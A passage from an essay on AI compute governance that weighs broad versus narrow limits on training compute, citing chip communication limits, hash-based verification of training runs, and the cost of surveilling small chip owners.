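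The draft provides much less evidence about the fourth premise, that governments would escalate after people evaded a narrow rule. Its designers propose the broad controls from the start and admit that the political will for them doesn't exist. Barnett and colleagues even argue the reverse, that controlling a few data centres now could spare people much greater intrusion later. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it, as well as everyone who might train another. That is a good argument for acting earlier, but the early controls would have to last, and efficiency gains make that difficult.

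Whether the controls would be worth their harm depends mostly on how great the danger is. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but think a race to superintelligence creates more. They say even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the restrictions. Someone who accepts that figure could reject the fifth premise, that the controls would do more harm than good, and still agree with critics about everything the rule would require.

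### How a limit could stay narrow

A government with a more modest aim could fix its threshold at a set number of data-centre chips. It would gradually lose control over any particular AI ability, as Toner expects, but the rule wouldn't extend to people who own fewer chips. Manufacturers could also build in a limit that needs no continuing surveillance. RAND researchers proposed in 2024 that chips exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that owners couldn't join small clusters into a large one. This wouldn't expose what people compute, but DiLoCo and similar training methods would weaken the limit because they need less communication.

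Inspectors can also check large runs without taking away a company's data. In a scheme like Shavit's, the operator records a hash of each snapshot of the model's weights. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it would expose any later change to the snapshot. An inspector later picks some stages of the run at random and has the operator repeat them on site. If the results match the recorded snapshots, the inspector has good evidence that the operator reported those stages honestly. If 1% of the stages were falsely reported and each check reliably exposed a false one, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one.

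Monitoring built into chips works only for chips that inspectors know about, so somebody still has to look for hidden ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version secure enough to use against governments that cheat secretly. Until then, their plan would rely on inspectors at the site or on operators switching the chips off.

Large developers will also keep an advantage as training gets cheaper. If everyone's algorithms improve equally, a company with 32,000 chips still has more than 200 times as much computing power as one with 150, and can usually train a better model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That money pays for experiments and serving customers as well as training, so a company can spend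 heavily while keeping each training run below 10²⁶ operations. A licence based on total computing power or spending would cover such a company without covering small laboratories.

A narrow limit can therefore keep the most capable models under supervision for as long as training them requires large facilities. But a rule meant to stop anyone from ever training a model that could help start a pandemic would eventually have to cover owners of 150 chips, and later owners of 25.
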